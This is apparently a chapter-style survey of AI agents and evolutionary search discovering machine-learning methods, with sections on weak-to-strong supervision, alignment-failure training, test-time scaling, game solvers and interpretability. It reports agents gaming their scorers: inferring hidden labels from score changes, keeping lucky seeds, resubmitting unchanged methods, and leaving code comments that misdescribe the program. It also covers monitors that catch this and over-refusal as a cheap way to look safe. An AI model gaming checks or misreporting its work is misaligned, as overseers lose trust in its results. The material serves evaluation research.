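The searches that produced Lion and DiscoRL were limited to the kinds of candidates their designers had specified, such as short programs or the weights of a network. In 2026, some researchers instead gave whole problems to agents, which are language models that run code and can work unattended for hours. The agents wrote training programs, ran experiments and studied the logs before choosing what to try next, so they could try roughly anything they could write as a program. As with learned update rules, a high score in the search doesn't show whether a method works elsewhere, and researchers tested this in three of these projects.

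### A weak teacher and a strong student

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes a team of agents working on weak-to-strong supervision, where a strong model has to learn a task from a weaker model's labels, which are often wrong. This is a stand-in for the problem people may face if they have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

The main task was to judge which of two chat replies is better. The teacher had about 0.5 billion parameters and the student 4 billion. The score is called performance gap recovered, or PGR:

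PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

Each term is performance on test data, and the ceiling is the strong model's performance when trained on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a student that is right 65% of the time has a PGR of 0.25.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days. Each had its own workspace, and they shared a forum and a store of code. They couldn't see the correct labels, but they could send predictions to a server as often as they liked and get back a PGR. The copies reached a PGR of 0.97 after 800 agent-hours, which cost about $18,000.

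The difference between 0.23 and 0.97 probably exaggerates the agents' advantage. The two people were tuning existing methods, and if they worked eight hours a day, they spent 112 hours on it. The agents also scored so many submissions on the test data that the test set became part of the search, which favours methods that scored well by luck.

Each agent started from a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. According to Anthropic's announcement of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), agents without these suggestions soon converged on a few ideas, and their final PGR was a little under three times the human baseline.

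### One plain method and one "alien" method

The agents called one of their methods MDL Curriculum, after minimum description length, the principle of favoring explanations that compress the data. The method sorts the training examples by the teacher's confidence in its labels. The student trains twice on the more confident half, then three times on the whole set at half the learning rate.

This method had a PGR of 0.68, and it is easy to see why it might work. If the teacher's confident labels are more often right, the student learns a reasonable rule before it trains on the noisier labels, and the smaller steps keep those labels from undoing that learning. If this explanation is correct, the method should lose its advantage when the teacher's confidence is unrelated to its accuracy.

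Wen and colleagues call most of the agents' ideas intuitive and simple, but they describe a few as alien, and their example is Overlap Density, which had a PGR of 0.75. It uses the strong model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each example inside the model, and gives every training example four marks:

- whether a simple classifier, trained on the embeddings of other examples, predicts the teacher's label for this one
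- how many of the example's nearest neighbours have the same label from the teacher
- how close those neighbours are
- how near the teacher's uncertainty is to a chosen middle level, at which it gives its preferred answer a probability of about 0.89.

The method puts the four marks on a common scale, adds them with different weights, and trains the student only on the top half of the examples.

The first two marks have a fairly clear purpose. The strong model already groups similar examples together, so a label that disagrees with its whole neighbourhood is more likely to be a mistake. The fourth mark is stranger because it penalises the labels the teacher is most confident in, which MDL Curriculum puts first. According to a comment in the pseudocode, excessive confidence is a sign of a shortcut. Wen and colleagues say that the agents usually ran ablations and removed parts that did nothing,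 but they don't report how much each mark contributes.

"Alien" here means that people would probably not have thought of the idea, though they may understand the method quite well once it exists.

### Mathematics, code and a production model

To test transfer, the researchers applied two methods that the agents had found on the chat task to two other tasks, judging whether solutions to mathematics problems were correct and judging whether code was correct. They could retune the settings but not add or remove parts. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still double the human baseline. The second scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse than its teacher on code.

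The 0.94 is good evidence that most of the best method's success was not due to luck on the chat test. The second method may have failed because it relies heavily on the strong model's answers before any training, which were much worse for code than for mathematics.

The researchers then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, using Anthropic's training system and data about which chat replies people find helpful. The best configuration gained 0.5 points, which is within the noise.

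The two accounts of this trial differ on which method it used. The research post names a method based on expectation–maximisation (EM), with a PGR of 0.78. The announcement says that Anthropic tried the agents' "most effective method", and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* repeats this. The research post is more specific, and its explanation of the result only makes sense for the EM method. If the research post is right, nobody has reported a trial of the method with a PGR of 0.97 on a production model.

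The EM method assumes that any of the teacher's labels may be wrong and checks them against the strong model's own preference between the two replies. It trains the student on the corrected labels, uses the student to correct them again, and repeats this once. On the Sonnet 4 data, the strong model's preferences were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to draw out what the model knew because they had it answer only "A" or "B", without reasoning first. They haven't tested this. The other method had a similar problem on code, where the student's initial answers were too poor to help.

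They also conclude more broadly that the agents' ideas tend to exploit the structure of particular data and models, and transfer only where that structure recurs. One trial of one method can't show how often such ideas will transfer at production scale.

### High scores from flaws in the scoring

Some agents raised their scores without getting better at the problem. On mathematics, one found that the most common answer to each question was usually right, and ignored the teacher. On code, agents ran the solutions to see whether they worked, or grouped them by which language model had probably written them and learned which groups were mostly correct. Others trained the same method with many random seeds and kept the luckiest result, or worked out hidden labels from small changes in the score.

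None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they closed one loophole, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was as low as about ten over hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic says that the researchers detected and disqualified entries that exploited loopholes. The researchers had also chosen the chat task for the main search because it was the hardest to exploit.

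Each task had a second test set that differed from the training data, which should in principle expose a method that depends on accidents of that data. The mathematics set contained problems from the AIME competition, and the code set contained harder problems from the same collection. The tricks that exploited patterns in the datasets still passed, most likely because the new problems had the same patterns. If the right answer to an AIME problem is also usually the most common one, the shortcut works there too, and making the programming problems harder doesn't hide which model wrote a solution.

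An out-of-distribution test like this catches a shortcut only if the new data lacks the pattern the shortcut relies on, and someone who doesn't know about the pattern can't make sure it is absent. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend searching on several datasets and testing the results on entirely new ones.

### Ten alignment failures

In an August 2026 follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked agents to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small language models. These included agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs, stating falsehoods under pressure, and obeying instructions hidden in a document. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours, and each candidate method got about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor.

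Each failure had three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the evaluator calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score a method had closed. It then took the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third scored zero. The agents submitted trained models instead of predictions and never saw the test questions.

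Chen and colleagues show that the winning methods closed between 26% of the gap (for agreeing with users' mistakes) and 96% (for exploiting a flawed measure of success). The top method beat the untrained model for all ten failures on a further benchmark that the agents did not know about. The researchers then picked one leading method for each failure, partly by its result on that hidden benchmark, and applied it to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The gains persisted, and they mostly held up in Petri, an open-source tool in which one language model invents scenarios and questions the model under test. This is better evidence of transfer than the April study offered, though the largest of these models had only 14 billion parameters.

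Another experiment suggests that the variety of benchmarks mattered. One team of agents worked on prompt injection, the failure involving hidden instructions, with a single benchmark. Its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but only 2.0% on a second prompt-injection benchmark and −11.9% on a third, where it made the model worse. Chen and colleagues repeated this with three teams working on jailbreaks, which are disguised harmful requests, and gave each team a different benchmark. All three teams improved on their own benchmark, but their best methods made almost no difference on average on the others. Like the comparison between Disco57 and Disco103, this supports the view that narrow evaluators lead to narrow methods. It also isolates the cause better, because a prompt-injection team with the same kind of agents had produced a method that transferred.

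Outside the search, the top-ranked method did little better overall than one from the middle of the ranking. Petri grades behaviour from 1 to 10, and lower is better. On deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, the mid-ranked method 5.4 and the top-ranked method 5.7. On prompt injection, they scored 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. Noise in the search scores could explain this pattern, but so could real improvements that get smaller towards the top of the ranking. Chen and colleagues tested too few methods to tell.

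Along with their gains, the methods did some harm that an evaluator did not detect. It rejected any method that clearly harmed the model's general ability, but it could detect only large drops. The model's ability to follow instructions fell with all ten reported methods, and with five of them it fell by 9.5 to 12 points. Each drop was within the margin of error, but chance alone would rarely move all ten scores in the same direction.

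Another check, for refusals of harmless requests, had more effect. In a run on a model with 32 billion parameters, agents tried to improve ten aspects of safety at once. The highest-scoring submission got 48 points, but the evaluator rejected it because it refused more harmless requests than the original model. The best submission that passed every check got 22. Refusing more requests is an easy way to look safe, and the researchers had expected it.

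Monitors flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods in the main runs for cheating. In most cases, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. None of the 39 was among the study's reported winners.

Searching directly on a large model avoids having to transfer a method from a small one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, and the best of more than 50 attempts closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit. The released version, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. The agent's data contained only about 2,400 examples. But the 65% comes from the same audit that guided the search, and Anthropic's training had to address far more than these ten failures.

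### Agents' methods and people's ideas

The follow-up also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in technical AI safety. Each person had up to eight hours to write a proposal for one of seven failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people could not run and revise their ideas, while the agents' best method was chosen from about 150 scored attempts.

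Anthropic's announcement of the study is less careful, stating that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and human researchers closed 20%. A chart in the paper suggests that these figures compare the average winner of an agent search with the average human idea. The best of the six human ideas for deception closed at least 51% of the gap, compared with 82% for the winner of the main run.

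On deception, the best human idea and the agents' winning method were both based on training the model to give the same answer under pressure as without it. The agents' version adds pairs of examples that differ only in that one contains a true statement and the other a false one, so the model can't learn simply to contradict whatever it reads. The human version concentrates on questions where the model had given in to pressure.

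This overlap is less surprising because the agents followed published work closely. To reduce agreement with users' mistakes, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own better answers, as an earlier paper had done. To reduce power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, a standard technique that trains a model to favour one answer over another. Most of these methods are therefore new combinations of known parts.

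The researchers also tried rejecting any proposal that a language model judged too predictable. This raised the winners' novelty ratings above those of the human ideas without lowering the winners' scores in the search. In the Petri audits, though, the more novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on agreeing with users' mistakes.

### A controller for $39.90

AutoTTS needed far less computation than either Anthropic study. It searches for ways to do test-time scaling, which means using more computation on a question to get a better answer. A simple way is to have a model answer the question 64 times and take a majority vote. A *controller* is a program meant to use this computation more efficiently by deciding when to start another line of reasoning, continue or abandon an existing one, or stop.

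Testing a controller normally requires running the language model repeatedly. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Improving LLMs*, avoided this by recording 128 lines of reasoning for each question in advance, with the model's provisional answer after every 500 tokens. A candidate controller reveals parts of these recordings, and the evaluator counts the tokens it uses. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote one controller in each of five rounds after studying the code, scores and logs of the earlier ones. The search took 160 minutes and cost $39.90, which apparently doesn't include making the recordings.

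The winning controller looks at the answers that have finished so far and calculates a confidence c, which is high when one answer dominates. It keeps a running average m, updated by

m ← (1 − α)m + αc,

and stops when m is high and not falling, so a brief run of matching answers isn't enough. If m is barely rising, the controller starts new lines of reasoning. Lines that agree with the leading answer get extra steps, and those that disagree for many rounds in a row get dropped. One setting, β, determines every threshold. At β = 1, for example, α is 0.3, m has to reach 0.97, and a line can disagree for 12 rounds before the controller drops it. Without this restriction to one setting, the search produced controllers that saved tokens at the expense of accuracy.

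Zheng and colleagues think people would have struggled to arrive at this combination by intuition, and The Decoder's *Researchers let Claude Code discover AI scaling algorithms* makes a similar claim in its headline, but nobody tested this claim. Running averages and thresholds are ordinary engineering tools, and a programmer can follow the whole program.

A reader has to follow the code and not just its comments. The comments describe a new scheduling system that shares out a limited number of steps and serves the most advanced lines first. The printed program has no such limit. Every active line gets its steps in every round, so the order makes almost no difference. Zheng and colleagues leave the scheduling system out of their list of the controller's mechanisms, but they don't report removing the listed mechanisms separately to see which ones matter.

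The search used questions from the 2024 AIME, and the controller it found was tested on two competitions from 2025. The table shows the average percentage accuracy on those two competitions. ASC, a method designed by people, samples answers one at a time and stops when the majority is clear.

| Model size (parameters) | Majority vote of 64 | ASC | Found controller, β = 0.5 | Found controller, β = 1 |
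|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 23.2 | 23.2 | 21.8 | 24.6 |
| 1.7 billion | 34.3 | 34.3 | 38.6 | 40.6 |
| 4 billion | 60.1 | 60.2 | 59.8 | 60.5 |
| 8 billion | 62.8 | 62.8 | 61.1 | 62.7 |
| Average tokens used | 1,083,000 | 507,000 | 331,000 | 622,000 |

Zheng and colleagues emphasise that, at β = 0.5, the controller matches the majority vote's average accuracy with about 69% fewer tokens. But the average accuracy combines a large gain on one model with small losses on the other three. The controller used 35% fewer tokens than ASC, though on the 4-billion model ASC used slightly fewer tokens and was slightly more accurate.

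The controller also worked on a model from a different family, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. With β = 1, it scored 27.2% on one of the 2025 competitions, compared with 26.7% for the majority vote, and used 46% fewer tokens. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, it matched the majority vote with far fewer tokens. The differences in accuracy are small, but the results show that a cheap search can find a readable method that also works on another model and subject. *From Pareto to Preference* (2026) describes a later system that uses previously found controllers as starting points when users have different priorities for accuracy, speed and cost. It still evaluates each new controller against the user's requirements before choosing one.

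### Complexity and "alien science"

In the April study, Wen and colleagues tracked whether agents were raising their scores by adding more and more tricks, which would make their methods harder to understand. They counted lines of code and lines of pseudocode, and had Claude rate the methods' complexity. All three measures rose with the PGR at first, then levelled off while the PGR kept rising, so the later gains did not require more complicated methods.

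In the August study, by contrast, complexity rose throughout the search for all ten failures. The two measurements aren't directly comparable, because Chen and colleagues had a language model rate written descriptions of the methods by how many interacting pieces each had. They found that the more complex methods scored higher mainly because they came later. Among methods from the same stage of a search, complexity was only weakly related to score, or the more complex methods scored lower. Neither study therefore suggests that better methods have to be more complicated.

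Wen and colleagues say that people can still understand all the agents' ideas, and in far less time than it would take to come up with them. But they predict that agents rewarded only for results will eventually produce "alien science", ideas that are hard to verify. Research would then be "no longer about understanding but merely hill-climbing". To counter this, they propose legibility training, which would reward agents for making their work understandable to people.

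Their complexity measurements don't show this happening yet, though five days is a short time to look for it. The measurements could also miss it, since a method can be short and still have no explanation.

The August study required agents to make their methods understandable but didn't train them to do so. Before testing a method, an agent had to write a short paper describing the idea, the reasons for it, the data and the related work, and it could not change the paper after seeing the result. A monitor, also a language model, compared the paper with the code and rejected the method if they differed in any important way. This check would probably have caught the misleading comments in the AutoTTS controller. But it can't establish that a method works for the reason given in the paper, because the agent writes that reason before running the experiment.

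## Taking found methods apart

Researchers take a found method apart to learn why it works, since held-out tests only measure how well it works on new problems. They can ablate it, removing one part at a time. They can also reverse engineer it by working out what each part computes, then check their explanation by using it to predict what the method will do.

Ablation is usually quicker because it needs no theory of how the method works, but its results can mislead. If two parts do the same job, removing either one alone changes nothing, so both look useless. Thompson's test of his tone circuit partly avoided this problem because he held each unneeded cell fixed while he tested the next. The results also depend on the test problems, since a part can matter a great deal on the problems used in the search and hardly at all on others.

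### Regret matching in two rounds

Li, Schultz and colleagues at Google DeepMind took a found method apart in this way in *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026). They had used AlphaEvolve to improve a standard way of solving games with hidden information, such as poker.

The standard method relies on regret matching. After each round, a player calculates each action's regret, which is how much more that action would have earned than the player's strategy did. The player keeps a running total of each action's regret and then plays each action with a probability proportional to its total, treating negative totals as zero.

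Suppose a player of rock, paper, scissors starts by choosing each action a third of the time, and the opponent plays rock. Rock would have earned 0, paper 1 and scissors −1, and the strategy's expected earnings were 0, so the regrets are 0, 1 and −1. The player switches entirely to paper. The opponent then plays scissors, and the player loses 1. Rock would have earned 1 and scissors 0, so the new regrets are 2, 0 and 1. The totals are now 2 for rock, 1 for paper and 0 for scissors, so the player next chooses rock two-thirds of the time and paper one-third.

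These strategies can change a lot from round to round, so the method returns their average. Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) applies the same idea at every decision point in a game, treating all the situations that a player can't tell apart as one decision point. The result is commonly measured by its *exploitability*, the average amount that players could gain by switching to their best reply while the others keep their strategies. Exploitability is zero at an equilibrium. If two people both play rock two-thirds of the time and paper one-third, each could gain 2/3 by always playing paper, so the exploitability is 2/3.

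Researchers have improved CFR by hand many times. One variant, CFR+, resets negative totals to zero after each round. In the example, scissors would enter the second round with 0 instead of −1 and finish with 1, so the player would still choose it a quarter of the time.

### What the search added

AlphaEvolve started from CFR+ and could rewrite how the program adds up regrets, turns them into a strategy and averages the strategies. The evaluator measured exploitability after 1,000 iterations on four small games: three-player Kuhn poker, two-player Leduc poker, a bidding game called Goofspiel with four cards, and Liar's Dice with five-sided dice. The search produced Volatility-Adaptive Discounted CFR, or VAD-CFR, which differs from CFR+ in several ways:

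- It shrinks the old totals at every iteration, and shrinks them more when recent regrets have been large. This is the volatility tracking in its name.
- It multiplies new positive regrets by 1.1 and lets totals go negative, but never below −20.
- It chooses a strategy from a forecast of the totals, which assumes that the next regrets will resemble the latest ones. The forecast counts for less as the run goes on.
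- It raises the forecast totals to the power 1.5 before turning them into probabilities. Totals of 2 and 1 would then give about 74% and 26% instead of 67% and 33%.
- It ignores the first 500 iterations when it averages the strategies, and gives later iterations much more weight.

Most of the main mechanisms, which Li and colleagues call non-intuitive, closely resemble earlier ones. Discounted CFR already shrank old totals at a fixed rate, and Predictive CFR+ already used forecasts. Researchers had also studied warm starts for CFR. The combination is new, and so is making the rate at which old totals shrink depend on recent regrets.

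Some of the program's features are visible from the code alone. At least five of its safeguards can never take effect at the printed settings. One caps an exponent at 4, but the formula for that exponent can't produce more than 3.5. The program also contains constants measured in units of payoff, such as the floor of −20, so VAD-CFR would behave differently if winnings were counted in cents instead of dollars. Regret matching isn't affected by that change, because the proportions stay the same.

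Reading a summary of a program is less reliable than reading the program itself. In the full code, a positive total keeps a fraction t^α/(t^α + 1) of its value at iteration t, where α falls from 1.5 to 1 as regrets grow. At iteration 100, the total keeps 99.9% when play is calm and 99.0% when it is volatile. A shortened listing in the same paper uses (t/(t + 1))^α, which gives 98.5% when play is calm and 99.0% when it is volatile. Volatility then makes the program discard less of the total, which is the opposite of the stated purpose.

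The averaging step is also easy to misread. Let m be the largest regret at a decision point. The strategy from iteration t gets a weight of

t^γ × √(1 + m/2) / (1 + m^1.5), with γ = 2 + 1.5 × min(1, m/2).

Li and colleagues say that this favours iterations with large regrets, and the code labels the square root as the part responsible. But the denominator more than cancels the square root when m is large. Together, those two parts multiply the weight by 0.61 when m rises from 0 to 1. The same rise increases the exponent γ from 2 to 2.75, which multiplies the weight by about 178 at iteration 1,000. Li and colleagues are right about the overall effect, but nearly all of it comes from the exponent.

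### What mattered, and on which games

Li and colleagues tested VAD-CFR on 14 games that the search had not used, and removed its parts to see which mattered. They report each change as a base-10 logarithm of a ratio of exploitabilities, so −1 means exploitability became ten times as high, and positive numbers are improvements.

Removing the volatility tracking gave a score of −0.842 on the four training games, meaning exploitability became about seven times as high. On the 14 test games, the score was −0.029, meaning it rose by only about 7%. The feature the method is named after therefore did almost nothing outside the games used to find it, and the method's performance on the test games came from three other parts.

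The researchers then produced a simplified method, WOP-CFR, which drops the volatility tracking. On the training games, it scored −0.802 against VAD-CFR, meaning its exploitability was about 6.3 times as high. On the test games, it scored +0.119, meaning its exploitability was about 24% lower. Someone choosing between the two by training score would have picked VAD-CFR, which did worse on the test games.

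This pattern is consistent with overfitting, and the search had few safeguards against it. It selected programs by their average exploitability on four games, with no penalty for length. Only one in five prompts asked the language model to focus on simplifying the code, while one in four asked for something unconventional. A part of a program that helped on one of the four games could therefore survive even if it wasn't useful elsewhere.

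With only four training games, one or two could account for most of the seven-fold change. WOP-CFR's advantage on the 14 test games is modest, and ten of those games are other sizes or versions of the training games. Only three come from families that the search never used (Colonel Blotto and two sizes of Battleship). If the test results influenced which parts the researchers removed, the test games were no longer fully held out for WOP-CFR.

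VAD-CFR came from a single search run, so another run might have found different parts. An early trial on a slightly different set of four games produced AOD-CFR, which Li and colleagues describe as more conventional. Like VAD-CFR, it treats positive and negative totals differently, boosts some positive regrets by a factor of 1.1, and gives later strategies more weight, but it changes its discounts on a fixed schedule instead of tracking volatility. Two runs are too few to show which ideas a search would usually find, though the overlap suggests that some are easier to find than others.

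The 500-iteration delay is another possible case of fitting to the test. Li and colleagues point out that the language model set the delay at 500 without having been given the evaluator's 1,000-iteration limit. However, the evaluation could still have selected for programs whose delay happened to suit a run of that length. Anyone who stopped VAD-CFR before iteration 500 would have no average strategy.

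### A second simplification

The same researchers also evolved part of another method, Policy Space Response Oracles (PSRO). PSRO builds up a collection of strategies for each player. At each step, a solver decides how to mix the existing strategies, and the program adds the best reply to that mixture. The search returned a solver called SHOR-PSRO, which blends two ways of choosing the mixture:

σ = (1 − λ) × (regret matching) + λ × (a mixture weighted towards the best single strategies).

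During training, λ falls from 0.3 to 0.05. The solver also gives a bonus to rarely used strategies, adds momentum to the payoffs and rescales them. Removing any one of those last three features changed the score by less than 0.02.

A simplified version, PM-PSRO, fits on a page. At each step, it subtracts the plain average of all the payoffs from each strategy's payoff and adds the result to that strategy's running total. It then sets the probabilities in proportion to the positive totals. Ordinary regret matching is almost the same, but it subtracts the current mixture's payoff instead of the plain average.

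To test the solvers on games unlike card games, Li and colleagues generated tables of random payoffs for three to five players, with 1,000 games in each of 12 settings. Both evolved solvers ended with lower exploitability than all the established ones in every setting. PM-PSRO was slower for about the first five steps, then matched or beat the more complicated version in several of the larger settings. These results are stronger evidence of transfer than those for WOP-CFR, because there are many games and they have none of the structure of the training games. They also show that a search can return a method that combines a simple, useful idea with many unnecessary parts.

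### When longer programs do better

Seleznyov and colleagues found a different pattern in their programs for detecting false claims. The more complex programs worked better on new datasets. To examine this further, the researchers counted the lines of code in the programs from each search and checked whether the longer ones scored higher on held-out claims.

Longer programs were consistently better with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, but not with the other four models, which included the newer Opus 4.6. In a typical search with Opus 4.6, programs of all lengths clustered around scores of 70 and 50, where 50 is no better than guessing. Seleznyov and colleagues suspect that Opus 4.6 proposed less varied programs, but they haven't tested this.

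Even where length and score rose together, the added length may not have caused the higher scores, because programs can get both longer and better as a search proceeds. This happened in Anthropic's August study.

The two studies can both be right. Li and colleagues removed parts from one method, while Seleznyov and colleagues compared different programs, often written by different models. The searches also differed in their protection against overfitting, because a set of four games provides far fewer independent checks on a new part than a dataset of factual claims does. Seleznyov and colleagues report no ablation of the 36 features in their best program, so a shorter version might do just as well.

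They did examine the weights that the program gives those features. They kept the features and used logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to choose new weights from the same training data. The new weights correlated only weakly with the original ones (−0.23), yet the programs performed about equally well. For a second program, the correlation was 0.06. This could be because the features overlap, so that many different weightings give similar totals. A reader who tried to explain the best program by its largest weights could easily mistake an arbitrary choice of weights for a discovery.

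The researchers say the evolved weights generalised slightly better than the fitted ones. Their figures support this only for the first program, where the fitted weights scored on average just under 0.01 lower on the eight other datasets. For the second program, the fitted weights scored higher by the same amount.

Neither simple nor complex programs transferred well to a new task, ranking a language model's longer answers by quality. On a scale where 0 is random and 100 is perfect, Claude's more complex programs scored between 53.7 and 54.5, while most of the simpler gpt-oss programs scored between 50 and 53. The probability that the model gives to its whole answer, which was the starting point for most of the searches, scored 54.4. The extra features in the complex programs therefore did no harm on this task but had no clear benefit.

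### Replacing a neural rule with something readable

Researchers can't simplify a neural network by deleting lines of code, as they can with a program. To get a readable version, they can look for a formula that imitates the network or ask a language model to write a new method for the same job. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, a 2025 comparison by Alexander Goldie and colleagues, tests both approaches on several learned parts of reinforcement learning.

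To get a formula, the researchers fed the network artificial inputs, recorded its outputs, and used evolutionary search to find an expression that reproduced them. The language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, instead started from a hand-designed rule and proposed changes after seeing how its earlier proposals had scored. Its code therefore replaced the network rather than translating it, so understanding the code doesn't explain what the network had learned.

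The table shows the results for five rules. LPO limits how far an agent's behaviour changes in one update. OPEN and the basic optimiser adjust the agent's weights. LPG is the 2020 update rule that preceded DiscoRL.

| Learned rule | Inputs | Formula imitating the network | Code from a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPO | 7 | About as good as the network | Worse on the training tasks, best on new ones |
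| Basic optimiser | 8 | Poor, with numerical failures on some new tasks | Best on both |
| OPEN without memory | About 20 | Failed | Failed |
| OPEN with memory | 20 | Not attempted | Better than the network on new tasks |
| LPG | 19 | Not attempted | Not attempted |

The formulas worked only for the rule with the fewest inputs. With OPEN, the search converged on nearly constant expressions. A rule with memory is even harder to convert, because the formula needs past inputs as well as current ones. For LPG, a formula covering a window of 20 steps would need 380 variables. The researchers concluded that turning a network into a formula is unlikely to improve it, contrary to a suggestion in the paper that introduced Lion.

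The language model did well partly by staying close to known methods. Its versions of LPO resembled PPO, the standard method it had started from, and its best replacement for OPEN with memory was very similar to Adam. Later attempts to use more of OPEN's inputs made the results much worse. The researchers also tuned the code's settings, such as the learning rate, for each test environment, an advantage the networks lacked. For LPG, the researchers had no suitable hand-designed rule to start from.

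Copying a network into another of the same size often slightly improved performance on new tasks, perhaps because the copy smoothed out some of the original's quirks, but it didn't make the network easier to read. The researchers rated the networks as bad for interpretability, the formulas as medium because they contained many unexplained constants, and the language model's code as good. These ratings are the researchers' own judgement, and nobody tested whether readers could predict what the rules would do.

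The comparison trained each learned rule only once because of the cost, so some of the differences could be luck. Even so, the failures with OPEN cast doubt on the hope of making every learned rule readable by rewriting it. The rules that most need explaining have many inputs and a memory, and for those the network was sometimes the only version that worked well.

### A network that adds by rotation

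Reverse engineering can sometimes explain a network without replacing it. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) explained how a small network did modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. They had trained a one-layer transformer, a small relative of the networks in language models, to add two numbers modulo 113. Gradient training found the weights, and nobody programmed in a method for adding.

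The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of those right but did badly on the rest. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%. This delayed success is called grokking.

The network turned out to treat numbers as positions on a circle. It represents a by the sine and cosine of wa, where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k, and does the same for b. It then combines them with a school identity,

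cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb),

and a similar one for the sine. This amounts to turning the circle by a and then by b. For each possible answer c, the network calculates cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is the right answer.

One value of k is enough in principle, but the right answer would score 1 and the best wrong answer 0.998. The network used five values (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added the results. All five waves peak together only at the right answer, so the gap is much wider.

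Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation in several ways. The network's final step uses a matrix to turn 512 internal signals into scores for 113 answers. A sine and a cosine at each of the five frequencies reproduced that matrix almost exactly. When the researchers removed those frequencies, the network did no better than chance. When they removed the other 95% of frequencies, it did slightly better than before. They also replaced the network's output with a weighted sum of the five cosines, and the error on unseen pairs fell by about 80%. These tests are much stronger evidence than an ordinary ablation, because the explanation predicted which changes would destroy the network's ability and which would improve it.

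The explanation also changed how people saw grokking. The researchers could now measure how much of the rotation method the network had learned at any point in training. This amount grew steadily while accuracy on new pairs was still low. Accuracy rose suddenly later, as the network lost the weights it had used to memorise examples.

A few lines of trigonometry describe nearly all of what this grid of 57,856 weights does, even though the grid looks like the incompressible strings in the counting argument. Nanda and colleagues don't appear to have published how many hours it took to find that description. Their paper has five authors, and the network they studied has one layer and does a sum that a programmer can write in one line.

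### What later work revised, and whether it scales

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) recounts how Zhong and colleagues found a second method in 2023, naming the rotation method "clock" and the new one "pizza". The pizza method uses the midpoint between two positions on the circle instead of adding the angles. Some networks learned several methods in parallel. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) adds that networks without attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different inputs, can do the task without the trigonometric identities. An explanation of one trained network therefore may not hold for another that does the same task.

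It may also not hold for another task. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which studied similar networks on a wider class of operations, described the waves as specific to modular addition. Multiplication seemed harder to explain because networks trained on it used nearly every frequency instead of a few. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that this came from looking for the wrong kind of wave.

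Multiplication becomes addition if each number is written as a power of the same base. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³. Adding the exponents gives 3⁵, which is 5 modulo 7, as is 2 × 6 = 12. When the researchers ordered the numbers by their exponents, the network's waves reduced to a few frequencies, as they had for addition. The network had looked uninterpretable because the researchers didn't yet have the right description, which is a reason to be cautious about concluding that a found method can't be understood.

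These networks all have one layer and do arithmetic that mathematicians already understood. Analysts could recognise sines and cosines because they had learned about them elsewhere. If a search found a method based on an idea that nobody had yet described, analysts could not recognise it in this way. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) reported that it was still difficult to fully understand how transformers and large language models do modular addition, particularly in theory.

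Parts of the approach have since worked on larger models. In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark reported that three language models with 6 to 8 billion parameters represent numbers on a helix and add them with a version of the clock method, though this explained only part of the models' behaviour. The same year, Anthropic researchers published a way to trace the steps a language model takes to reach an answer. They said it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that understanding the steps took a few hours even for a prompt of a few dozen words.

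## Comparisons with human players in chess and Go

People may be able to learn from a method found by computer search even if nobody has explained how it works. Chess and Go let us test this, because programs that learned by playing against themselves are now far stronger than any person, and records of expert games go back long before these programs existed. According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, no human Go player has passed an Elo rating of 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. Elo ratings predict how often one player will beat another.

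In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 × 19 grid. A player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones, removing it from the board, by filling the last empty point next to it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

### Self-play and tree search

AlphaGo and AlphaZero, both from DeepMind, combine neural networks with a tree search. For any position, the networks give a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. The search then explores possible continuations. At each position it has already visited, it follows the move with the highest value of

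Q + cP√N / (1 + n).

Q is the average result the search has found after that move, P is the network's probability for the move, N is how often the search has visited the position, n is how often it has tried the move, and c is a constant. When the search reaches a new position, it adds the network's estimate of the result to the averages for every move on the way there. After many repetitions, the program plays the move it tried most often. An unlikely move has to wait, but its turn can still come as N grows. (AlphaTensor adapted this search to matrix multiplication.)

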